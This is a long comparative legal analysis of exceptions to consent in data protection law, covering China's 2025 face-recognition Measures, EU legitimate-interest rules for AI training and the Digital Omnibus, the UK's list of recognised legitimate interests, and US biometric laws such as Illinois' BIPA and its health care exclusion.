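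The state regulations that Article 26 refers to came in 2025. The State Council's 34 articles on public security video systems took effect on 1 April, according to Xinhua's *China tightens public security camera management for privacy protection* (2025). They ban cameras in hotel rooms, dormitories, bathrooms and changing rooms, require prominent signs, and restrict passing on or publishing footage. An administrative regulation like this could have added new exceptions under the PIPL's catch-all clause, but the provisions Xinhua describes are mostly limits.

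### The face-recognition Measures, article by article

The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued face recognition rules in March 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 June. The two bodies had published a draft in August 2023. CSET translated the final rules as *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025).

**Article 2** excludes research and development and algorithm training from the Measures, so none of the later articles applies to them. A company that gathers two million faces to train a model need not keep them on the device that captured them, or report the collection to the CAC. The 2023 draft had no such exclusion. Gong and Luo list the redefined scope among the changes in the final text. The CAC said it made those changes to avoid excessive restraints and to balance security with innovation.

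CSET's introduction calls the article a "loophole" that allows "apparently unrestricted" use for training. Baker McKenzie finds it unclear whether the PIPL still covers the excluded work, but tends to think it does. The law firm has the better argument, because Article 2 excludes training only from "these Measures", and two ministries cannot suspend a statute. If the PIPL does apply, its Article 13 has no ground for research or training. A developer would need each person's consent, or would have to use faces that are already lawfully public, and even then get consent whenever the use has a major influence on the person. The developer would still escape the duty to file, so the CAC may never learn that the collection exists.

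The exclusion's scope is also uncertain. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's original text (2025), the words for "face-recognition technology" come before both "research and development" and "algorithm training" and may qualify both, in which case only work on face recognition is exempt. CSET's translation would also exempt the training of other algorithms, for example by a firm that runs recognition software over shoppers' faces to train a model that guesses ages.

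Articles 5, 8 and 10 all give way to other rules, but Article 10 gives way to a wider range of them. Article 5 requires organisations to tell people who is processing their faces, why and for how long, unless laws or administrative regulations waive the notice. Article 8 requires face data to stay on the device and off the internet, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise or the person separately consents. Article 10 forbids using face recognition as the only way to verify someone where another method would work, but it gives way to any "other national regulations". That phrase is not limited to laws and administrative regulations, so a single ministry might be able to remove the guarantee of an alternative.

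Article 10 is also weaker than the draft, which would have required organisations to prefer non-biometric methods that did the same job. An office block with working entry cards would have had to favour them under the draft, but the final text lets it install face-recognition gates and keep a card reader for anyone who objects. The Supreme People's Court had already protected people entering their homes, and Baker McKenzie notes that Article 10 extends similar protection to every sector that the Measures cover.

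PIPL Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information, including biometric data, and states no exception. Read literally, it would require consent for every face scan, even when one of the six alternatives to consent applies. Article 6 of the Measures requires separate consent only "where facial information is processed based on individual consent", so those who rely on an alternative do not need it. The Future of Privacy Forum had read Article 29 the same way in 2021.

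Article 13 repeats the PIPL's conditions for equipment in public places and bans it in private areas such as changing rooms. It omits the PIPL's limit on reuse, which still applies.

Article 15 requires an organisation to file with the provincial cyberspace office within 30 working days of storing the faces of 100,000 people. It must report its purposes, security measures, number of stored faces and impact assessment. The draft had set the threshold at 10,000, according to the Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology*. A gym chain that stores the faces of 60,000 members would have had to file under the draft but now does not. Volokh expects few people to notice threshold changes of this kind.

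The threshold also applies only to stored faces. A shop that checks 300,000 visitors a year against a list of 400 banned customers, and immediately deletes all other scans, stores only 400 faces. Filings therefore cannot be used to measure the share of processing that relies on exceptions, because the people scanned without consent are mostly missing from them.

The draft would have barred anyone from using face recognition to analyse race, ethnicity, religion or health without consent, except for national security, public safety or emergencies. The South China Morning Post's *China to tighten the rules on use of facial recognition technology* pointed out how broad the security exception was. The final Measures dropped both the ban and its exceptions, so such analysis falls under the PIPL's general rules on sensitive information.

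### Stricter for companies than for the state

Private companies still have more duties than they did before 2025. They must assess the impact before they start scanning faces, keep the records for at least three years, offer an alternative to people who refuse verification, and not pressure anyone into it on the pretext of better service. In CTILS's *Practical Guidelines for Facial Recognition Filing* (2025), the law firm Dentons advises companies to count each person once across all uses of facial recognition, from payments to staff clocking in, and to keep proof of notice and separate consent.

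By July 2025, 69 organisations in Beijing had begun to file, according to Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing's digital rule*. Officials promised regular inspections in transport, sport, education, logistics and other sectors, including checks on informed consent at hotels and gated communities. They attributed the campaign to public complaints. Regulators had already punished companies over consent. Paulger and Dorwart describe an earlier investigation by the industry ministry that led to fines or suspensions for more than 100 organisations. Gong and Luo describe a property developer that put up signs at its sales site saying it used face recognition. The authority still found a violation, because the signs left out the true purpose and the company had not obtained consent.

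Meanwhile, the state has been building a central identity system. Article 11 of the Measures encourages organisations to verify people through national databases, so that companies collect less face data. A national online ID took effect in July 2025. People get it through a Ministry of Public Security app, using their identity card and their face. It is voluntary, but the groups Chinese Human Rights Defenders and Article 19 warn that it gives the government more power to monitor speech. Having fewer company databases would reduce leaks and commercial reuse, but would also put more information in one place that consent does not govern.

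The PIPL applies to state bodies, and Article 34 limits them to what their legal powers allow and their duties require. But they do not need consent to carry out those duties, and Article 35 lets them skip even the notice if it would impede their work. Zhao (2022), in *Informed Consent in the Performance of Government Duties*, argues that an agency should have to identify a specific power, not just its status as an agency, and that consent still applies in some cases, especially for sensitive information. The wording of Article 29 supports Zhao, but Article 6 of the Measures weighs against this view.

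Someone has to enforce Zhao's limits. The CAC, the lead regulator, shares an organisation with a Communist Party office and lacks the independence that EU law requires of data protection authorities, as *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) points out. The CAC wrote the Measures with the Ministry of Public Security, which keeps the database of fugitives that Baker McKenzie uses as its example of identification. If a police bureau claims that a search of station cameras falls within its statutory duties, the bodies reviewing that claim are part of the same government.

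## The EU: legitimate interest and AI training data

China's legislators refused to let companies weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use. In the EU, private companies that train AI models on material from the web often rely on that weighing, under the legitimate interest ground in Article 6 of the GDPR. But ten million public posts will include some about illness, religion or sex, and those come under the consent rule in Article 9. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would change the law on both ordinary and sensitive data.

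### The three steps

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the EU's national regulators, adopted its final guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on 10 November 2026. The guidelines set three conditions, and a company must meet all of them and document how before it starts. This would apply, for example, to a company that wants to build a chatbot from ten years of public posts on a social network.

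A company first needs a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly articulated and already present. Building a chatbot that answers questions in Portuguese would probably qualify, but collecting posts because they may be useful for some future product would not. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if no law forbids the activity.

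The company must then show that the processing is necessary. It can't use this ground if it could reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively by less intrusive means. The tennis association had trouble with this second step because the court pointed out that it could have asked its members first. The possibility of asking for consent is therefore relevant to necessity. A club with a membership list has little excuse for not asking, but a developer that copies posts from thousands of websites usually has no way to reach the people who wrote them.

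Regulators therefore look at how the developer chooses its data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), opened for consultation in July, suggests considering synthetic data, defining precise collection criteria, and leaving out websites that structurally contain certain types of data or clearly oppose scraping. A developer following that advice would skip a forum for cancer patients rather than copy it and filter the data afterwards.

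In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the effect on the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. A politician who posts a speech expects strangers to reuse it, but someone who wrote about a divorce at nineteen, under a nickname that old friends would recognise, probably doesn't expect a chatbot to learn from it. The company's case is stronger if it adopts safeguards such as deleting names early, making it easy to object, and reducing the risk that the model repeats its training data word for word.

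The EDPB had already applied these steps to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. The board accepted that legitimate interest can support building and running a model, and gave providing a chatbot to assist users as an example of an interest that may qualify. It listed facts that bear on people's expectations, including whether the posts were public, where they came from, and whether their authors knew that their data was online. It also suggested leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object, and letting them opt out without giving a reason.

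The opinion also considered what happens if the developer got the balancing wrong. If the finished model is anonymous, so that nobody is likely to extract personal data from it, the earlier breach does not make its later use unlawful. Regulators can still fine the developer for the training or order it to delete data. Even so, a company that expects its model to pass the anonymity test takes less risk in training first and arguing about the balancing later.

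The company writes the assessment and acts on it without a regulator's advance approval, just as the shop with the camera decides for itself that a safety exception applies. The EDPB says that legitimate interest is not a last resort, but nobody should choose it automatically, or unduly extend it, because it seems less constraining than the other grounds.

### Meta's public posts

The best-known court test of the three steps came in May 2025. Meta had announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on the public posts and comments of adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It would not ask for consent, but users could object. A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused it on 23 May.

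The judges accepted that building AI was a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would serve it as well, since Meta needed a great deal of data and could not reliably anonymise all of it. They then found that Meta's interest outweighed that of its users, relying on the EDPB's opinion and giving weight to the limits Meta had set. Meta would use only posts that anyone could already see, including through search engines, and would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had notified users, who could keep their posts out of training by objecting or by making them private.

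The organisation also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data across their services without consent. The court answered that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not link any particular user's records. This interpretation is contestable, because a consent rule against combining data protects people less if companies may put everything into one dataset as long as they don't sort it by person.

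The Cologne ruling came from urgent proceedings, so the judges assessed the case only provisionally. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, rejected a similar application because it was not urgent, and so never reached the balancing of interests. The Cologne decision does show that a court applying the GDPR as it stood could permit large-scale training without consent. But the court was assessing a specific design, and a developer that scraped private groups or gave no notice could not rely on the same reasoning.

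Objecting also works better for some people than for others. A Facebook user who read the notice could fill in a form, but a woman who has never had an account may still appear in her brother's posts and would have to learn about the training some other way. If she objects after the training has finished, she may keep her data out of the next model, but the company can't easily remove what the current one has learned.

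### Why special categories are harder

Legitimate interest is not among the ten exceptions in Article 9, so passing the balancing test does not permit a developer to use health data or data about religion. Explicit consent would, but the developer chose legitimate interest because it couldn't ask people for it. The exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" covers a man's posts about his own diabetes, but not his sister's post that he is back in hospital, because he did not publish that.

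Filtering reduces the amount of special category data in a training set but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion posts, and 0.5% of them, or 50 million, reveal something in a special category. A filter that catches 95% of those still leaves 2.5 million in the training set. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless posts, it discards 199 million of them, about four for every sensitive post it catches. A stricter filter would miss fewer sensitive posts but discard more harmless ones.

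The Court of Justice's interpretation of the law leaves little room for sensitive data that remains in a dataset. In a 2023 case, also about Meta, the court said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that, on a strict reading, this would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

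Judges have found one way around this. In 2019 the Court of Justice considered search engines, which also gather sensitive pages without looking for them. It held that the ban binds a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", in practice when somebody asks it to remove a result. The Cologne court reasoned similarly about Meta's training data. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB now says that this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, if the developer takes measures to prevent both its collection and its spread, and that each case needs its own analysis.

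The comparison with search engines justifies tolerating accidental collection better than it justifies keeping the data afterwards. A search engine can remove a link from its results within days of a complaint, but an AI developer has to retrain its model or add an output filter, which may miss a rephrased version of the same fact.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to settle both questions by statute. Under a new Article 88c, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law required consent or the interests of the people concerned prevailed. They would have to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an eleventh exception, for AI, to the ban on processing special categories of data. Developers would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove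 any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of data, responded in February 2026 with Joint Opinion 2/2026. They criticised the AI clause far less sharply than the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. According to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, the two bodies favoured the clause as long as it came with safeguards.

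The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, were more hostile at first. They dropped Article 88c from their second compromise text, dated 15 April, and left it out of the third, in May. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) observes that much of what remained of the Commission's GDPR reforms had moved into EDPB guidance and recitals. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which can influence how courts interpret it but are not binding like its articles.

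The May text kept the exception for sensitive data but narrowed it. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the exception would no longer cover data collected through prompts, the questions and instructions that people type into an AI system. This limit is sensible because, while a developer copying the web collects health data by accident, one that keeps its customers' chats knows that people ask chatbots about their symptoms and can ask those customers for consent.

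The AI clause came back within months. Ireland began chairing the Council's negotiations in July, and a leaked Irish draft contained the clause under a new number, Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, published the draft on 21 September in *AI: EU Member States plan "digital expropriation" of Europeans* (2026), together with a German proposal to loosen the rules further. The group points out that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

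Several governments objected. Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data, and then to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not single out a technology. Others had pressed for an explicit right to object, which the Irish negotiators added in early October.

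The member states agreed their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/2026, on 21 October and published it the next day. It contains Article 88bis and a narrow exception for sensitive data. According to KIberblick, the exception allows such data only as an incidental residue. A company that finds some must delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties.

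German sources and noyb describe Germany's role differently. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, and KIberblick reports the same. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans* (2026) describes the Council as acting with Germany's support. Both accounts can be true if noyb means that Germany supported the AI clause and the others mean the vote on the whole package. Germany had reasons to vote no that were unrelated to protecting training data. It wanted an impact assessment beforehand, objected to the treatment of trade secrets, and disliked the new limits on how often websites may repeat a cookie request. It had also asked for certain companies, charities and individuals to fall outside the GDPR entirely, which would go far beyond Article 88bis. Some governments that usually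 side with Germany did not support that idea.

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the three institutions can negotiate a final text only after that. A joint draft by Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's June summary, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,500 amendments, and the two lawmakers in charge disagree sharply. Stroebele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla calls for real deregulation and doubts that Europe will ever have leading technology companies unless it permits more use of data.

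### Does Article 88bis change the law?

noyb says the mandate would make using personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. In its view companies could feed decades of chats and social media posts into AI products, including data about people who were never their customers. It dismisses the safeguards as empty, because the mandate points to the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR and the duty to take protective measures in Article 24, and both already apply.

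Others think the clause confirms the existing legal position. KIberblick notes that providers already often rely on legitimate interest for training, that this legal basis was disputed, and that the balancing test remains because Article 88bis refers to the legitimate interest ground, which includes it. *Digital Omnibus: No Relief for Data Protection in AI* (2026), which discusses the Commission's version, predicted little practical benefit for companies, since each case would still depend on what data they use, for what purpose and at what risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke welcomed the Commission's amendments as clarifications and saw no fundamental reversal of policy. The Cologne ruling and the EDPB's 2024 acceptance of legitimate interest for AI support this view.

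noyb overstates its case on the wording, because the mandate keeps the reference to Article 6(1)(f), and a company that relies on that article has to meet all three conditions. noyb is right that the mandate's right to object adds little when a company relies on legitimate interest for training, since Article 21 already gives people that right. But according to KIberblick, the mandate extends the right to AI processing on any legal ground, which would help, for example, people whose data a company uses under a contract.

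The right to object seems to have become weaker since the Commission's proposal, which would have made it unconditional. Under Article 21, a person must object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company may continue if it shows compelling reasons. Meta let people opt out without giving reasons, and the Cologne court counted that in Meta's favour. If the final law mentions only Article 21, a developer could argue that legislators considered an unconditional right and rejected it.

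The more persuasive criticism is about how regulators and companies would behave under the clause. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *The Digital Omnibus* that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable. Volokh gives some reason to expect this, since he argues that people tend to treat an existing law as evidence that what it allows is proper. A judge weighing a chatbot developer's interests against those of the people in its training data might be reluctant to side with the people after legislators had named AI as a suitable case for legitimate interest.

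Even an article that only clarifies the law can change what companies do. In the cost model example from the theory section, a company preferred not to ask for consent if it put the chance of a fine below 7.6%. Suppose its lawyers estimate the chance at 10% because the law is disputed, so it asks for consent. If a new article settles the dispute and the estimate falls to 3%, the company stops asking, although a court would have decided its case the same way before and after. People who would have refused lose the chance to do so, just as they would if the article had created a new permission.

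The clause covers operating AI systems as well as training them, and it names a technology instead of a purpose. A supermarket that uses a spreadsheet to rank its customers by likely income affects them in the same way as one that uses a machine-learning model, but only the second could cite Article 88bis. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had a good point here. The EDPB requires a clearly articulated interest, and "using AI" does not meet that requirement.

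### Pseudonymised data

A less prominent part of the Council's mandate could take some training data out of the GDPR. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes, so that only someone with additional information can identify the people in the data. The Council kept the definition of personal data unchanged, but KIberblick reports that a new Article 25a would treat pseudonymised data as not personal for a third party that can't identify those people.

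If a travel website replaced its customers' names with numbers and sold five million complaints to an AI developer, the website would still need a legal ground for the sale. If the developer couldn't work out who wrote the complaints, it would need no legal ground and wouldn't have to balance interests or answer objections. The GDPR would apply again if the developer passed the complaints to someone who could identify the customers. The article would work as a scope exclusion for the developer, so the developer's training run would not appear in any count of uses without consent.

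The Court of Justice took a similar approach in September 2025, when it held that pseudonymised data is not personal for everyone in all circumstances, so this too is partly a restatement. The approach is hard to apply in practice because people write names, towns and dates into their complaints, and a language model can be good at connecting such clues. Under the mandate, the EDPB would explain what adequate pseudonymisation requires, and that explanation would be as important to training data as the new article.

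### Narrow conditions for cookies

The same mandate treats reading data from people's devices very differently. It keeps the consent rule in the ePrivacy Directive and attaches tight conditions to each of the rule's six exceptions. A website needs no consent to compile its own visitor statistics if the figures are anonymous and aggregated and the site or a contractor acting for it does the counting. Neither may share the data with third parties, link it to data from elsewhere, or use it for another purpose. Media companies may measure their audiences under the EU's media freedom law with pseudonymised data, but may not track people beyond their own service.

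These conditions are strict enough to exclude some familiar products. An analytics company that offers free visitor counts to a million websites and uses the results to improve its advertising would fail several of the conditions, so those websites would still have to ask visitors for consent.

Websites that do ask for consent would have to let visitors refuse with one click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months after a refusal. The Commission had wanted six months. It had also wanted websites to obey a choice that the user sets once in the browser, but the Council removed that requirement. Rudl reports that Germany and France had opposed the browser setting because of its possible effects on European business. Governments thus made it easier for websites to skip some consent requests but rejected the change that would have made refusing easiest. Member states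 would have 24 months after the law takes effect to write the new rules into national law.

### The UK's fixed list

Britain has kept the GDPR in its own version since leaving the EU, and amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act created a separate legal ground for "recognised legitimate interests". A company relying on it must show that using the data is necessary for a purpose on a list, but need not weigh that purpose against the interests of the people concerned, because Parliament has done so for every case in advance. The list covers:

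- giving data to a public body that says it needs the data for its official task
- national security, public security and defence
- emergencies
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime
- safeguarding vulnerable people

Training AI models is not on the list, so a British developer still has to carry out the ordinary three-step test. So does a company that wants to send direct marketing, which the act mentions only as an example of what may be a legitimate interest. The hardware shop with a face-recognition camera could use the list's crime item as its ordinary legal ground and skip one balancing exercise, but the list does not lift the ban on processing special categories of data.

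A minister can add to the list through regulations that Parliament must approve. Any new item has to serve one of a set of public objectives, such as public security or crime prevention. These include "an important economic or financial interest" of the country, so a future government might try to argue that AI development qualifies. Later rules can therefore extend a list that looks closed, as they can under the catch-all clause in China's PIPL, although the British additions require a vote.

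### One use under each approach

Suppose a regional newspaper wants to train a model on its readers' comments so that it can hide abusive ones. The comments include names, and the newspaper does not want to ask 200,000 readers for consent.

Under open balancing, as in Article 88bis, the newspaper would write its own assessment. Moderation would probably pass, since readers can expect it. If the newspaper later wanted to sell the comments to a chatbot company, it could invoke Article 88bis again, but it would have to write a new assessment, again by itself.

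An exception drafted like the one for visitor counts might permit training without consent if the newspaper trains the model itself, uses it only to moderate its own comments, and neither shares the comments nor combines them with other data. It would not permit the sale. It also would not let the newspaper pool its comments with those of five other small papers to get a better model, even if every reader would have been happy with that.

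Under the British approach, the newspaper could use the crime item to detect threats of violence without any balancing. It would still have to apply the three-step test to detect insults, because ordinary rudeness is not a crime.

| Approach | What the company must show | How it can widen | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open balancing (Article 88bis) | A lawful interest, necessity, and a balance in its favour | The company interprets its own interest more broadly | The written assessment |
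| Narrow conditions (cookie exceptions) | That it meets every condition | Legislators amend the text | Whether data was shared, linked or reused |
| Fixed list (UK) | A listed purpose, and necessity | Ministers add items with Parliament's approval, or companies read an item broadly | The stated purpose and the evidence of necessity |

Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards supports narrow conditions where the same situation comes up millions of times, as it does with visitor counts. AI training varies more, and a list of conditions drafted in 2026 could be out of date before member states had applied it. That is a fair argument for balancing, but legislators could keep the balancing test for AI and still add conditions that do not depend on how the technology develops. These could include a right to opt out without giving reasons, a minimum period between notice and training, and a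 ban on using the data for anything except the stated model. Every developer would then have to give notice and offer an opt-out, two of the things Meta did that persuaded the Cologne judges.

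## The United States: state biometric laws and what they leave out

A chatbot developer in Cologne may weigh its own interests against those of the people in its training data, but a company in Chicago that wants to scan faces must get each person's written agreement. Illinois law lists no exception for security, research or legitimate interest. People still lose the protection of this law, and of related laws in Texas, Washington and Colorado, mainly because the legislatures excluded certain organisations, data or purposes.

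### Written release and the right to sue

Illinois' *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), or BIPA, covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina and iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry. The ACLU of Illinois, which led the effort to pass the law, says in its guide *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)* that it passed unanimously. Before a company collects this data, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. It must then receive "a written release", meaning informed written consent or an electronic signature.

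Illinois requires a signed release but lets employers make it a "condition of employment", so a warehouse can turn away an applicant who won't sign. That signature would probably not count as freely given consent under the GDPR.

Under BIPA, a company also may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" someone's biometric data, even with that person's consent. A gym, for example, could not sell a member's template even if the member had signed a form allowing it. The company may share the data without payment if the person consents. It may also do so without consent to complete a financial transaction the person requested, to obey another law, or to answer a warrant or subpoena.

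None of those clauses would help the hardware shop with a camera over its door. The shop would need a signed release from every shopper before the scan, including the great majority who match nobody on its list. In Australia, Bunnings could rely on the impracticability of asking everyone, but in Illinois a shop that can't get every release can't use the camera.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation may sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or for actual damages if they are higher. Fixed sums matter because few people could prove how much the misuse of a fingerprint had cost them. Meisel (2023), in *State high court finds medical personnel exemption to biometric information privacy law*, counts more than 2,000 BIPA lawsuits since about 2018. In 2020 Facebook settled a BIPA class action for $650 million, and more than a million Illinois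 residents received over $400 each.

People can also sue as a group. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, approved a class of hundreds of thousands of people who had used Amazon's "virtual try-on" tool (Maatman and Zmick 2025, *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*). A class of 300,000 people could claim at least $300 million for negligence.

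### Banks and government contractors

BIPA does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution subject to the privacy title of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on customers' financial information. A bank could therefore scan the face of everyone who enters a branch so that staff can greet the wealthiest customers by name, and BIPA would not require it to get their consent or delete the scans. Legislators may have wanted to spare banks two sets of privacy rules, but the exclusion applies even if the federal rules don't cover face scans.

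The other exclusion covers a contractor, subcontractor or agent of a state or local government body "when working for" that body. A security company could run face-recognition gates at city hall without asking anyone, but would need a written release from each person at the private office block next door, even if the visitors and equipment were the same.

Both exclusions are at least easy to check, because a court can tell from public records whether a company is a regulated bank or holds a city contract, without assessing its motives.

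### Fingerprints at the medicine cabinet

The health care exclusion is much harder to apply. BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier leaves out "information captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored "for health care treatment, payment, or operations under" HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy.

In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, nurses sued their hospitals over cabinets that dispensed medicine only after a fingerprint scan. They said nobody had given them the notice or obtained the consent that BIPA requires. The hospitals replied that the scans served patients' treatment. According to Midpage's summary of the case, they also argued that the fingerprints secured the drugs and created audit trails.

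The nurses argued that the whole exclusion covers only patients. HIPAA protects patients' information, they said, so a nurse's fingerprint cannot be information "under" HIPAA. Business Insurance's *Ill High Court rules hospital employees exempt under BIPA* (2023) reports that the state appeals court agreed, reasoning that legislators would have excluded all health workers expressly if they had wanted to. The nurses' lawyer warned that the hospitals' reading could remove biometric privacy protection from as much as 10% of the Illinois workforce.

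The hospitals' best argument rested on the word "or", which joins the two halves of the exclusion. Judge Mikva, dissenting in the appeals court, thought the first half depended on where the information came from and the second on what it was for. The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously adopted this reading in November 2023. As Maatman and Zmick (2023) explain in *Illinois Supreme Court Endorses Broad Interpretation Of The BIPA's "Health Care Exception"*, the court noted that treatment, payment and operations are things a hospital does, so a fingerprint taken for those purposes can come from anyone.

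The court had the better reading of the sentence, since a second half that covered only patients would add little to the first. But that reading leaves nurses without a say over their fingerprints, even though a hospital could give a badge and a PIN to any nurse who objects. The justices anticipated the worry that the exception would grow, and wrote that they were not creating "a broad, categorical exclusion" for health workers.

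Employers tested that limit within three years. Debra Townsend, a nurse at a Cook County care home, had to scan her hand to clock in and out. The home argued that the scans were part of health care operations because it sent the resulting payroll records to its regulators. The appeals court rejected the argument on 31 August 2026. Its opinion, reproduced in law.co's *Townsend v. Estates of Hyde Park* (2026), cites a federal explanation of the HIPAA rules that lists payroll as a support function outside the definition of health care operations. The judges wrote that if clocking in were exempt too, it was "hard to imagine what, if anything, would be left" of BIPA for health workers.

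Justice Wilson, who agreed with the result, proposed a more precise test. A scan would be exempt only if the employer could tie it to an identifiable patient's records, for instance when a fingerprint opens a drawer for a named patient and the system records the event in that patient's medication log. An auditor could apply this test by sampling scans and looking for the matching entries.

### Sunglasses as health care

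Online shops have claimed the same exclusion. Many scan a customer's face through a phone or laptop camera to show how glasses would look. In February 2023 a federal judge dismissed a claim against Dior over its try-on tool for non-prescription sunglasses, according to Inside Class Actions' *Dior's Virtual Try-On Tool Fits in BIPA Healthcare Exemption, Illinois Court Says* (2023). According to The Fashion Law's *Dior Escapes BIPA Eyewear Try-On Suit Thanks to "Healthcare" Exemption*, Judge Bucklo accepted that users might be surprised to learn they were patients, but did not think it "such a stretch" to count trying on sunglasses as health care.

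Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain from screens, relied on each half of the exclusion in turn. In state court it argued that its online customers were patients in a health care setting. The trial judge dismissed the claims over prescription eyewear but let those over non-prescription glasses continue. The Illinois Appellate Court then held in *2024 IL App (1st) 231826* (2024) that a person trying on non-prescription sunglasses is not a patient under the exclusion. When another customer sued in federal court, Gunnar argued instead that it had collected the scans for treatment, and won.

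The Seventh Circuit reversed Gunnar's win on 10 July 2026. In *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC*, available on FindLaw, Judge Easterbrook wrote that the try-on service was apparently "aesthetic, not medical", because the scan was meant to show how the glasses looked. He also inferred from the words "under HIPAA" that a company claiming the exclusion must itself comply with HIPAA. The legislature probably wanted to avoid regulating the same data twice, and that purpose doesn't support excluding a company that follows neither law. Gunnar can still try to prove that the tool improves the fit of prescription glasses.

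Between 2023 and 2026, courts first widened the exclusion and then restricted it, though the legislature did not change its wording. The restriction came because customers and employees could keep bringing new cases. A regulator acting alone might have had little reason to pursue a maker of computer glasses.

### What a breach costs after 2024

The legislature did change what companies pay. In early 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan creates a new BIPA claim. Under that rule, an employer with 200 workers who each scan a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, without a valid release could face $200 million in damages for one year's 200,000 scans, even at the lower rate.

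Since August 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method has committed "a single violation". The person can claim "at most, one recovery", so the employer in the example would owe $200,000. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the change to lawsuits that were already pending. One plaintiff, Reginald Clay, had alleged that the Union Pacific railroad scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. His maximum claim fell from $7.5 million to $5,000, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

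The plaintiffs argued that the amendment erased violations that had already happened. The judges answered that the legislature had changed the section on remedies but not the duties, and that Illinois law applies such changes to pending cases. Illinois's appellate courts had not yet decided the question when the law firm Thompson Coburn published *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

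Even the reduced damages are a strong deterrent. In the cost example from the theory section, asking for consent cost the company €0.40 per person, mostly from refusals. If the company faces a $1,000 award per person, and a euro is worth about a dollar, skipping consent saves money only when the chance of paying is below 0.04%. That threshold doesn't depend on how many people the company scans, because total damages, unlike the fixed fine in that example, grow in proportion to that number.

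The cap removes most of an employer's incentive to stop scanning unlawfully. After the first unlawful scan of a worker's finger, further scans add nothing to what that worker can claim for the collection, unless continuing turns a negligent violation into a reckless one. Disclosure has a separate cap for each recipient, so passing the same fingerprint to a second payroll company could still add an award.

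### Texas: AI training and security

Texas has a similar consent rule. Under the Texas Legislature's *Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier*, a company must inform a person and get consent before capturing biometric data "for a commercial purpose". The consent need not be in writing. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*.

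Until the end of 2025, the Texas law exempted only voiceprints held by financial institutions. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, signed in June 2025, added two far broader exclusions from 1 January 2026. One covers the "training, processing, or storage" of biometric data in developing or offering AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The other covers AI systems for preventing, detecting or responding to security incidents, fraud, harassment or "any other illegal activity".

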